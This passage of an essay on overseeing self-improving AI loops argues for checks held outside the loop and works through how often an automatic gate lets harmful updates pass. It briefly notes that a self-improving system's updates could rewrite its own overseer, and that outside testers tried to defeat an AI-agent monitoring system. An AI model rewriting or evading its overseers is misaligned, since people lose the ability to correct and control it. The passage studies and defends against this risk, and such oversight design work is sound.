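There is good evidence for trusting only constraints held outside the loop. An agent's goals may not decide which versions survive, SICA's updates could rewrite its own overseer, and bacteria can lose their repair systems while adapting successfully. Placing a check outside the loop protects it from this kind of loss, but it can still fail, because the theorems on automatic gates apply wherever the gate is.

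The opposing view is that outside reviewers can't keep up unless the loop also checks itself. A reviewer who needs a week for each update cannot approve ten a day. The developer could make the loop wait for review, but the loop would then lose most of its speed, and a competitor might not wait. An agreement among developers to slow down together would reduce this competitive pressure. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it.

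Outside reviewers could use AI to speed up their reviews. It would help most with routine work such as writing tests and searching logs. It would help less with judging the results if the reviewing model had the same blind spots as the model under review.

The two views can be partly combined, because a check can run inside the loop even if no update can change it. An automatic gate can examine updates as fast as the loop produces them, while outsiders control the gate's code, pass mark and records. The outsiders can then use their limited time to test the gate. METR did related work in March 2026, when it tried to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents.

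Suppose a loop makes 70 updates a week, of which 7 are harmful. Without a gate, all 7 accumulate before a weekly review. A gate that stops 90% of harmful updates lets through an average of 0.7 a week. People outside the loop can test the gate by giving it 100 updates that they know to be harmful. If it stops only 50, it is probably letting through about 3.5 harmful updates a week, and they should repair it before the loop continues. The test may still miss a weakness that none of the 100 examples triggers.

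A faster loop would cancel the benefit. At 700 updates a week, with the same share of them harmful, a gate that stops 90% of harmful updates would again let 7 through before each review. To keep that number at 0.7, the designers would need a gate that stops 99%, a review that takes less than a day, or someone with the authority to limit the loop to ten updates a day.
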